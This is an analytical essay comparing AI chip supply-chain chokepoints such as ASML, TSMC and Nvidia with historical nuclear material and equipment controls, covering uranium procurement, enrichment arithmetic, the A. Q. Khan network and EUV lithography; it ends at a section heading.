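# AI chip chokepoints compared with nuclear material controls

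## The claim, and what "tighter" could mean

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with very few suppliers, no close substitute and high barriers to entry. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic behind AI systems; the best known are data-center GPUs from the American company Nvidia. Their supply chain has several chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make most of the best AI chips. The United States and some of its allies have used these chokepoints to limit China's access to advanced chips. Nuclear material controls are older. Since the 1970s, a group of supplier states has restricted trade in uranium, plutonium and the equipment that produces them to hold back proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that did not have it.

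Some people who expect that AI can be governed argue that its hardware passes through fewer hands than uranium ever did. If they are right, governments have already coped with a material that was harder to control.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the claim its most concrete form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They study compute, the computing power that trains or runs AI systems, which can be counted in operations or in chips. Their appendix covers the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their nuclear export rules by consensus, and the group's list of dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. Each of those goods has, by their count, between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the compute supply chain have only one.

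It's a striking pair of numbers, and it is easy to repeat as though it compared uranium with chips. It doesn't.

### What the count covers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) has two sets of guidelines, one for items that serve only nuclear purposes and one for dual-use items. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible) is on the nuclear-only list, along with reactors and enrichment equipment. The dual-use list includes machine tools and lasers. So the figure of 6 to 59 describes the widest part of the nuclear trade, the general industrial goods that a weapons program also needs, while the figure of one describes the narrowest part of the chip trade.

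A supply chain is as tight as its tightest step, so it makes sense to single out ASML or TSMC on the AI side. But they should then be compared with the tightest nuclear step, which isn't machine tools. If the comparison covers dual-use goods like machine tools, the AI side should include a data center's cooling equipment, power equipment and cabling, which many firms make.

There is also some doubt about who the count includes. Sastry and colleagues attribute it to Doyle (2019), *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*, a 480-page edited handbook, but give no chapter or page. The most likely source is its chapter on clandestine procurement networks by Ian Stewart, who ran King's College London's Project Alpha program from 2010 to 2020 (Stewart 2023, *Ian Stewart's Publications*). In October 2016 the college published a table of such counts, *Commercial producers of NSG controlled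 dual-use goods* (King's College London 2016), which gives approximate numbers of producers of selected goods in countries *outside* the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

We can only guess whether the 6 and the 59 come from that table. If they do, they measure how many makers are outside the group and could undercut it, which is not how most readers would understand them. World totals would be higher, since many of the best manufacturers are in member states, and nuclear supply would look even looser. The matching number for AI would be the count of capable makers outside the states that restrict chip exports, which depends mostly on China.

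Any such count is rough. In *Calling All Actors*, Hobbs and Young (2015) complained that nobody had a good picture of which kinds of firm make dual-use items, and they described production spreading to developing countries and surging in China. A safer reading of "59" is "dozens, and probably rising".

### Two chains side by side

The manufacturer count is a passing remark in an appendix whose main business is a wider analogy between compute and uranium. Sastry and colleagues line the two up roughly like this:

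| | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Uranium ore | Silicon and other materials |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake, a uranium concentrate | AI chips |
| Slow, costly step | Enrichment | Training in a data center |
| Result | Low-enriched uranium for power, or highly enriched uranium for bombs | A trained model, below or above some level of capability |

For both AI chips and nuclear material, turning a common material into a dangerous product takes a long and expensive process, and outsiders have some hope of monitoring that process.

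The problem with the second row is that yellowcake is the material enrichment changes, whereas a chip is the equipment that processes data during training. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chip processing data resembles a centrifuge enriching uranium, and that a data center resembles an enrichment plant.

Chip controls have more in common with controls on nuclear equipment than with controls on nuclear material. Much of nuclear control is bookkeeping, in which inspectors check how much material entered a plant against how much left it. They couldn't do the same with data, because anyone can copy it. A chip, like a centrifuge, keeps working after its first use. One that reaches a forbidden buyer will train one model after another, or do some quite different job, until it wears out or becomes obsolete.

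The centrifuge version of the analogy does have one big advantage, which is that the arithmetic carries over. Nuclear analysts speak of breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Roughly:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ enrichment work the plant does per year

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

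A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days. This assumes that the network between the chips keeps up, which is a real constraint. Taking away chips makes training slower, just as taking away centrifuges makes enrichment slower.

The two cases differ in the numerator, the amount of work required. Physics roughly fixes the enrichment work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium. The operations needed to reach a given AI capability fall as algorithms improve, so the same stock of chips can do a little more every year. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may therefore determine when an actor gets a capability more than whether it does. They also note that chips give off no radiation for a port detector to pick up, and that once a trained model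 is published, others can run it without repeating the training.

### Who uses the comparison

Sastry and colleagues find the analogy mainly encouraging. They cite the nuclear system as evidence that institutions can govern a coveted dual-use technology worldwide. They choose chips because chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is very easy to copy. They suggest that governments may want to consider tracking chips from the factory to the data center, perhaps with unique identifiers and inspections, but they prescribe no particular policy and disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

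Others ask for more. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should treat AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from rogue actors. Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, has proposed "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and jointly deny key inputs to states that don't join. Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms control, thinks verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable if inspectors focus on chips. Matthew Yglesias, writing for general readers, has cited ASML's position as a reason to think AI can be governed.

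These proposals need different things from the hardware. O'Keefe's club works only if the states outside it can't buy or build chips elsewhere. Baker's treaty could bind rivals that both have plenty of chips, provided each can see what the other is doing with them. The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang has to prevent even small quantities of chips from being diverted, which would matter little under a treaty between great powers.

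This comparison belongs to a larger literature that draws lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for these lessons to be useful. Hatz replies that most of the useful work doesn't depend on close similarity.

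Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into a standoff in which rivals deter each other by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Others look to nuclear history for warnings. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed in part because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in American dominance, and rivals might object to a scheme that froze one country's lead in AI for the same reason. The history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once made similar ones about the bomb.

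That is a good defense of the analogy in general, but not of the claim about chokepoints. "Chips are tighter than uranium" is a factual comparison between two supply chains. If the facts are wrong, the claim is wrong, even if it is a helpful way to think.

### The case against

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers (June 2025), takes the opposing view. It argues partly that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, which few people on the other side would deny. Its points about supply concern excludability and the value of partial success.

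A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and few actors can get either. The essay argues that AI has no comparable input. Compute comes closest, and the essay grants that its production is highly concentrated today. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. An export cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. On this view, the few companies that dominate the chip trade have only a temporary lead.

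One part of this argument is weak. AI Frontiers contrasts AI know-how, which spreads by copying, with nuclear technology's dependence on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials. But plutonium and enriched uranium are made in reactors and enrichment plants rather than mined, and they are scarce because the industrial processes are difficult. Advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. If that makes fissile material excludable, it also makes chips excludable to some degree, so the argument has to be about how excludable each one is.

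The better objection is that the chokepoint is temporary, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long the lead will last, and a five-year lead calls for a different policy from a twenty-five-year one. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain time and discusses what governments should do with it, while Sastry and colleagues say society will need to use that time to prepare. They disagree mainly about how long the controls will work and how much will get through them in the meantime.

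Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so what matters most is whether a state has one at all. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, though the essay allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence might be different. It argues that nuclear-style prevention therefore makes little sense for AI. But gradual value can also help whoever enforces the controls. One successful bomb program is a complete failure of nonproliferation, while a buyer who smuggles in a few thousand chips gains only the computing power of those chips. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly where a violation begins.

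### Five measures

"Tighter", then, has been standing for several different things, and it helps to pull them apart.

| Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | How many firms or states can provide the item now? |
| Time to build a substitute | How many years would a determined outsider need to make its own? |
| Leakage | How much of the supply reaches buyers whom the rules exclude? |
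| Ease of detection | How likely is anyone to notice a violation of a given size? |
| Share of world supply | What fraction of it does a violator need? |

A supply chain can be tight in one of these senses and loose in another. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design in the figures that Sastry and colleagues used, but chips still reached prohibited buyers because a single maker's goods can pass through any number of resellers. Nuclear buyers used middlemen long before this. Hobbs and Young recount that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, bought from companies in more than ten states through front companies and transshipment hubs.

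It also doesn't show how long a monopoly will last. The most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which suggests that a rival would need a long time to copy them. But a substitute doesn't have to be a copy. Some analysts think older methods could produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently, and an outsider who cares more about having chips than about their price may accept that.

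A crate of chips is harder to find at a border than uranium is. Chips become easier to find once tens of thousands of them are running together, because they need a very large building with the power and cooling to match. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

How much leakage a control can tolerate depends on the share of world supply a violator needs, which people tend to forget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violator needs one part in 100,000 of the world's supply of some material. A control that stops 99.9 percent of diversion still leaks a hundred times what the violator needs, if the violator gets all of it. Now suppose another violator needs 5 percent of the world's supply of some machine. A control that leaks 2 percent will hold, at least until several years of leaks add up. The second control works better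 even though it leaks twenty times as large a share, and this comparison doesn't depend on the number of manufacturers.

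## How tight the supply of nuclear material was

### Cornering the ore

Governments first tried to control the bomb by controlling its ore. In June 1944, more than a year before Hiroshima, the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust, a secret agency that bought uranium and thorium around the world. (A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233, which also works in a bomb.) The trust's chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. He wanted to secure a supply for that program and deny it to other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) covers this diplomacy from 1943 to 1954.

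Groves first had to find out where the ore was. His staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to *Combined Development Trust* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). To keep Congress from asking questions, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

The Belgian Congo had supplied 68 percent of the Manhattan Project's uranium by the start of 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. Belgium's foreign minister set out the terms in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944). The Trust would get ore containing 3.44 million pounds (about 1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The two governments would also have first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium until that contract was complete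 and for ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep some ore for research and ordinary industry, but it needed the two governments' agreement to use the ore for energy.

In December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported the results to the committee that oversaw the Trust. His headline figure was a 97 percent share of current output, higher than the share of the data-center GPU market that makes Nvidia look like a chokepoint. His other figures were less comfortable:

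| Type of ore | Share held by the Trust's group of nations | Who held the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not listed |
| Large low-grade deposits, ready for early development | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, ten or more years ahead, at any cost | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves didn't think the last row mattered much yet. He wrote that the Soviet Union probably couldn't use its ore unless it completely ignored production costs. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he also told the committee that he had no evidence of high-grade Soviet deposits. He hoped to exhaust the Congo mines within ten years, which would leave little there for anyone else. The committee reaffirmed the Trust's policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits, although Groves had conceded in his letter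 that complete control was impossible.

The Soviet Union did ignore the cost. Its geologists searched the whole country and found promising ore in Central Asia, but the sites were so remote that roads and mines would take years to build. In the meantime, the Soviet Union mined in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948, according to the museum's account, it had enough uranium for work on an industrial scale. That year Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skilled people and scientists to match the Manhattan Project, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

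Uranium turned out to be about as common in the Earth's crust as tin. The Trust controlled the ore that was cheap to mine in 1945, but a government that badly wanted a bomb didn't need cheap ore. The scheme may well have delayed the Soviet Union, which had to open mines in a hurry, but nobody knows by how much. On the five measures above, there were very few suppliers, and building a substitute took about four years.

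### Why the barrier moved

Uranium ore alone is not enough to make a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using a weight difference of around one percent.

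The other route is plutonium, which the Soviet Union used for its first test. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium. The chemistry is ordinary in principle, but the fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Producing fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). So once ore was plentiful, the useful place to apply controls was the plants that processed it.

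### One bomb's worth of work

Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in a mass *F* of feed and splits it into a mass *P* of enriched product and a mass *W* of waste, which engineers call tails. If *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, the work is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as a batch gets purer in either one. With masses in kilograms, the result is in the usual SWU.

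Take a bomb's worth to be 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount international inspectors treat as significant. At 90 percent enrichment that is 27.8 kg of product. Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, which fixes the feed:

F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W) = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,060 kg

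That leaves about 6,035 kg of waste. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so:

SWU ≈ 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 ≈ 5,360

One bomb therefore takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 SWU. The Belgian contract alone covered uranium oxide containing roughly 1,320 tonnes of uranium, enough for more than 200 such bombs.

A country with spare ore can also get by with less enrichment. If it leaves 0.4 percent in the tails instead of 0.3, it needs 8 tonnes of uranium but only about 4,700 SWU. Ore and enrichment partly substitute for each other, which is another reason restricting the ore supply is a weak control.

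The amount of equipment needed to provide 5,360 SWU depends heavily on the machine used. A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed, so that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall. Because one machine separates little material, engineers link many in a cascade, adding machines in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow.

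| Centrifuge | SWU per machine per year | Machines needed for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gernot Zippe's design, about 1960 | 0.43 | 12,500 |
| Iran's IR-1 | 0.8 | 6,700 |
| Modern European machines (rough estimates) | 40 to 100 | 54 to 134 |
| American Centrifuge, in 2006 tests | 350 | 15 or 16 |

The IR-1 figure comes from USIP's *Iran's Centrifuges*. The last row measures only capacity, because sixteen machines would be too few to fill every stage of a practical cascade.

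Centrifuges can also produce far less than their design allows. Wood and colleagues calculated in 2008 that 5,904 centrifuges of the Pakistani type on which Iran based the IR-1 could make over 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, enough for about three bombs. At the output Iran has achieved, the same number of centrifuges would make not quite enough for one bomb a year.

### From Oak Ridge to a cafeteria

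The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and gave up on them because they kept breaking. Its main enrichment plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly faster. Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.004 at most, so a plant needs a huge number of stages, each with its own compressor. A centrifuge typically multiplies the ratio by 1.2 to 1.5, and even a cascade of first-generation centrifuges needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade.

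*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who wrote the 2008 article with Wood and Glaser, on how much smaller enrichment plants became. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 12,000 workers at its wartime peak and a single roof covering 44 acres. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a high-school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp put the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

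A diffusion plant is hard to hide because it uses so much power. According to Wood and colleagues, it uses about 10,000 watts per square meter, while a centrifuge plant uses about 160, much like a food-service building. Infrared cameras therefore can't pick out a centrifuge plant. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks. What does leak is undetectable more than a few kilometers away, so inspectors would have to know roughly where the plant was before they could find it.

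Wood and colleagues put the size of a covert plant at 500 square meters, less than the area of two tennis courts. But that plant would start with low-enriched uranium, the kind that fuels power reactors. Most of the separative work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so a country that already has reactor fuel can reach weapons grade about three times faster than one that starts with natural uranium.

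The same arithmetic makes declared plants dangerous. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and operators can flush it in under an hour. They could feed low-enriched uranium back through an existing cascade and begin making weapons-grade material within days.

### Kemp's case against supply controls

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. A centrifuge's output rises steeply with its speed, but faster centrifuges need stronger, lighter materials. A bomb program without those materials can make up for the lower output by building more of the basic machines.

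His evidence is mostly historical. According to Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thirteen of the twenty countries that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Jenkins was Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Australia's program began in the 1960s with a staff of two.

American officials had foreseen this. In a 1960 study for the US government, Union Carbide concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. Its engineers thought a country like Sweden would need about five years to start producing highly enriched uranium, one like Brazil six and a half, and one like Egypt eight, with help from a more industrialized country. A team of no more than 15 people then built and ran a cascade within 15 months, making all the parts themselves. The National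 Security Archive published these studies in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). In 1964 Union Carbide raised its estimate for the most industrialized countries to eight years, or five if they knew something of the American work.

Zippe's design also became public. Zippe, an Austrian, developed it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and reproduced it at the University of Virginia. His 1960 report is still in libraries.

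Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research program. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for political, bureaucratic and cultural reasons. Most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to because they didn't want one enough. He therefore thinks governments should focus mainly on the reasons states want weapons, such as fear of a neighbor or a wish for status.

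The historical record is good evidence that more than a few countries can make centrifuges, but weaker evidence that "nearly all states" can. Some of the countries that succeeded alone, such as Sweden and Italy, were industrial economies with plenty of good engineers. Poor or badly run states, which are often the ones that worry people most, may find the same design much harder to build.

### How much time denial bought

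The best reply to Kemp comes from cases where suppliers refused to sell and the buyer lost years.

Pakistan is the clearest example of supply controls delaying a nuclear program. Between 1978 and 1981, the United States sent about 300 démarches (formal diplomatic requests) asking other governments to stop particular sales to the program. *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981) estimated that these requests had delayed Pakistan's enrichment by about two years. France stopped a firm from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows Pakistan had ordered, and Switzerland seized about 500 rotors, the first batch of an order for about 6,500.

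Williamson worked for the arms control agency that had started nearly all these démarches, so he was judging his own side's work, but his claims were modest. The aim was to tie up Pakistan's scarce engineers by making them build parts the country would rather have bought. The obvious long-term drawback is that a country that has to make its own parts learns how to make them.

Other officials were more pessimistic. The CIA warned in December 1978 that the West's best efforts had fallen short and that Pakistan might still get the main parts it was missing, as the Wilson Center recounts in *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The Carter administration came to accept that export controls couldn't disrupt Pakistan's buying enough, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. It also tried diplomatic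 pressure and inducements.

Denial worked far better on a single large plant. France began building a reprocessing plant for Pakistan at Chashma but pulled out in 1978, partly under American pressure. Pakistan tried to buy what it needed to finish the plant from other suppliers, but the building stood as an empty shell for decades. Very few suppliers can build a reprocessing plant of that size, whereas a centrifuge plant is made of thousands of small parts, many of which an ordinary engineering firm can make.

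Iran took even longer, receiving its first centrifuge drawings and components in 1987 and beginning to test its first full cascade of 164 machines in April 2006. Later, a shortage of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuge parts, sharply limited the number of IR-1 centrifuges it could make, according to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security reported in Dawn. The institute's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* found that controls on materials may also have held back one advanced model, the IR-2m. Iran had more success getting around the controls for two others, the IR-4 and IR-6. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* likewise found that sanctions had slowed the program but not stopped it.

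It's hard to tell how many of those nineteen years were due to the controls, partly because Iran didn't start serious research until the late 1990s. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, found that even with foreign help, Iran, North Korea and Libya hadn't cut their development times much, because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that drawings don't convey. That fits Kemp's view that good organization matters more than access to goods. Albright and Hinderstein, by contrast, think Iran probably couldn't have managed centrifuge enrichment without its foreign suppliers.

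Kemp accepts that controls make the work slower and can keep a state from building high-performance machines, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a delay of a few years is worth much. A delay is valuable if a government uses the time to change the other side's mind, or if the program collapses on its own in the meantime, as Libya's did but Pakistan's did not.

### The Khan network

Iran's foreign supplier was A. Q. Khan, whose network is the main example of a nuclear supply chain leaking. In 1974 he was a metallurgist in the Netherlands, working for Urenco, the British, West German and Dutch enrichment consortium. After India's nuclear test that year, he copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan. He then used his European contacts to equip the plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

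At that time, only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had working centrifuge plants. Enrichment looked about as tightly held as advanced chipmaking does now, judging by the number of owners, but a single employee with access to the drawings was able to start the leak.

The parts came from ordinary trade. Pakistan bought inverters, which regulate the speed of a centrifuge motor, from the British operations of an American firm, Emerson Electric. Inverters have many industrial uses, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list then covered only specifically nuclear goods. British officials acted too late to stop one shipment.

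Khan later turned from buyer into seller. Iran was a customer from 1987. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting. Libya ordered the most, a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Khan had to buy or make about a million parts for it, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. The order also included uranium hexafluoride and a weapon design.

For Libya, the network spread the work across several countries. A factory in Malaysia called SCOPE machined many of the centrifuge parts. Invoices in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* show that its aluminum came through a Singapore dealer with a German parent company, which had bought it from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia. Investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops in all, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied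 N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* that one branch, in South Africa, was building a system to operate 1,000 centrifuges when police raided it. Finished parts went through Dubai, where the network repackaged them.

In October 2003, American and Italian authorities had the German-owned ship BBC China searched at Taranto, Italy, and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The shipment was the Malaysian factory's fourth. Libya soon gave up its program, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

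Khan's main suppliers were in countries with working legal systems. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reported by Agence France-Presse, traced nuclear-related goods to companies in at least seven countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Britain. All seven now belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The estimate of 6 to 59 makers may cover only those outside the group, in which case it would exclude companies in all seven countries.

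Libya's case also shows that measuring leakage by what crosses the border can be misleading. Libya bought more from Khan than anyone else did but never had a working enrichment plant.

### The market now

Commercial uranium supply is again concentrated, though far below the 97 percent of 1945. In 2024 Kazakhstan mined about 39 percent of the world's uranium, Canada about 24 percent and Namibia about 12 percent.

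Enrichment is more concentrated. In 2022 four companies had nearly all the world's capacity: Russia's Rosatom with about 44 percent, Urenco with 29, China's CNNC with 14 and France's Orano with 12. This concentration is a chokepoint for an electric utility, which needs a large supply every year at a reasonable price. It matters much less to a bomb program, because one weapon takes only about a ten-thousandth of the world's annual output of either uranium or enrichment.

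The low price of buying from the big four also does little to stop a country from building its own enrichment plant. Wood and colleagues calculated that enriching uranium at home, even at three times the market price, would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear electricity. A government can present that expense as cheap insurance against losing its fuel supply. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could also make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

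## Lithography and chip fabrication

Chipmaking has become harder over time, whereas uranium enrichment became easier as plants shrank from the size of Oak Ridge to the size of a cafeteria. Each generation of chips has needed costlier machines and larger factories, and fewer companies have kept up. Of these, ASML and TSMC matter most for AI chips.

### Printing a circuit

A chip begins as one small rectangle on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The factory, or fab, builds the circuit up in layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the steps for a single layer:

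1. A machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. The lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, which carries the pattern for that layer, and projects a shrunken image of it onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern, leaving some of the film bare.
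5. Reactive gases etch away the bare film.
6. For some layers, a beam of ions changes the electrical properties of what remains.
7. The fab strips off the leftover photoresist and starts the next layer.

A wafer can take six months and hundreds of steps to finish. Each layer has to line up with the one below it to within a couple of nanometers (millionths of a millimeter).

Light spreads out at the edges of a pattern, which limits how fine a line it can print. The limit follows the Rayleigh criterion:

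smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and in a single exposure it can't go below 0.25. With k₁ at 0.3, the main types of machine compare like this:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
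| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV), low NA | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, High NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

An immersion machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises its numerical aperture (NA). Low-NA EUV machines use light with a wavelength 14 times shorter, but they print features only about three and a half times finer because their NA is lower than an immersion machine's.

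Chip generation names such as "5 nm" are labels, and nothing on a 5 nm chip has to measure five nanometers. Roughly, DUV immersion machines serve the generations from 40 nm down to 7 nm, and EUV machines serve 5 nm and below. A fab can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures, which is how some manufacturers have made 7 nm chips without EUV. Every extra exposure requires another mask and more steps, and increases the chance of defects.

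### Inside an EUV machine

No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine produces it from tin. A laser hits a falling droplet of molten tin twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma at about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which radiates EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former head of policy work at the UK AI Security Institute.

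Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary mirror would absorb the light too. EUV mirrors have hundreds of layers, each a few nanometers thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little of the light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections add up. Even so, a good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors less than 3 percent is left, so the source has to be very bright.

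ASML doesn't make all this itself. The German company Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors. Each light source has more than 450,000 components, and Dylan reports that only Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary, can build one, together with the German laser maker Trumpf. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists heavy dependence on a few suppliers that are the only source of a key component among the company's business risks, and the company's accounts show loans to Zeiss's chip-optics business.

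ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, but counting it alone understates how narrow this chokepoint is. A rival would also need equivalents of Zeiss, which makes the machines' optics, and Trumpf, which makes their lasers. A.Q. Khan's network faced no comparable barrier because it could get most centrifuge parts from ordinary workshops.

### How ASML became the only maker

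ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and ASM International, with help from the Dutch government. In its early years, subsidies paid for about half its research. But much of the basic work on EUV was American. When Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for it in 1996, Intel set up a consortium, EUV LLC, to continue the work.

Japan's Nikon and Canon were the obvious companies to turn that research into machines, but trade tensions between the United States and Japan kept them out. ASML had started its own EUV program with Zeiss in 1998, and the two efforts merged in 1999 with support from Intel, which wanted more than one supplier. ASML received a license to build EUV machines. The other candidate was Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which already belonged to the consortium. ASML bought it in 2001 and became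 the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

Intel's plan to broaden its choice of suppliers therefore left it with only one. Politics and a well-timed purchase had as much to do with this as engineering did, but the monopoly still seems hard to undo. The original patents no longer keep competitors out, because patents last about twenty years, yet nobody else sells an EUV machine. ASML shipped its first machine for high-volume production only in 2018, two decades after it started working with Zeiss. Estimates of the development cost run to tens of billions of dollars.

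Some of the knowledge behind ASML's lithography machines isn't written down. ASML's engineers work alongside the machines in customers' fabs, and jobs such as replacing the wiring around the tin nozzle take hands-on experience. Montgomery found the same obstacle in centrifuge programs, where drawings alone were never enough.

ASML took twenty years to develop EUV lithography, while the Soviet Union needed only four to overcome Anglo-American control of uranium. A latecomer to EUV would probably need less time than ASML, which spent part of those twenty years finding out whether the technology could work at all. A latecomer could also hire people who have already worked on it, as Pakistan in effect did with uranium enrichment when A. Q. Khan came home.

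### About 65 machines a year

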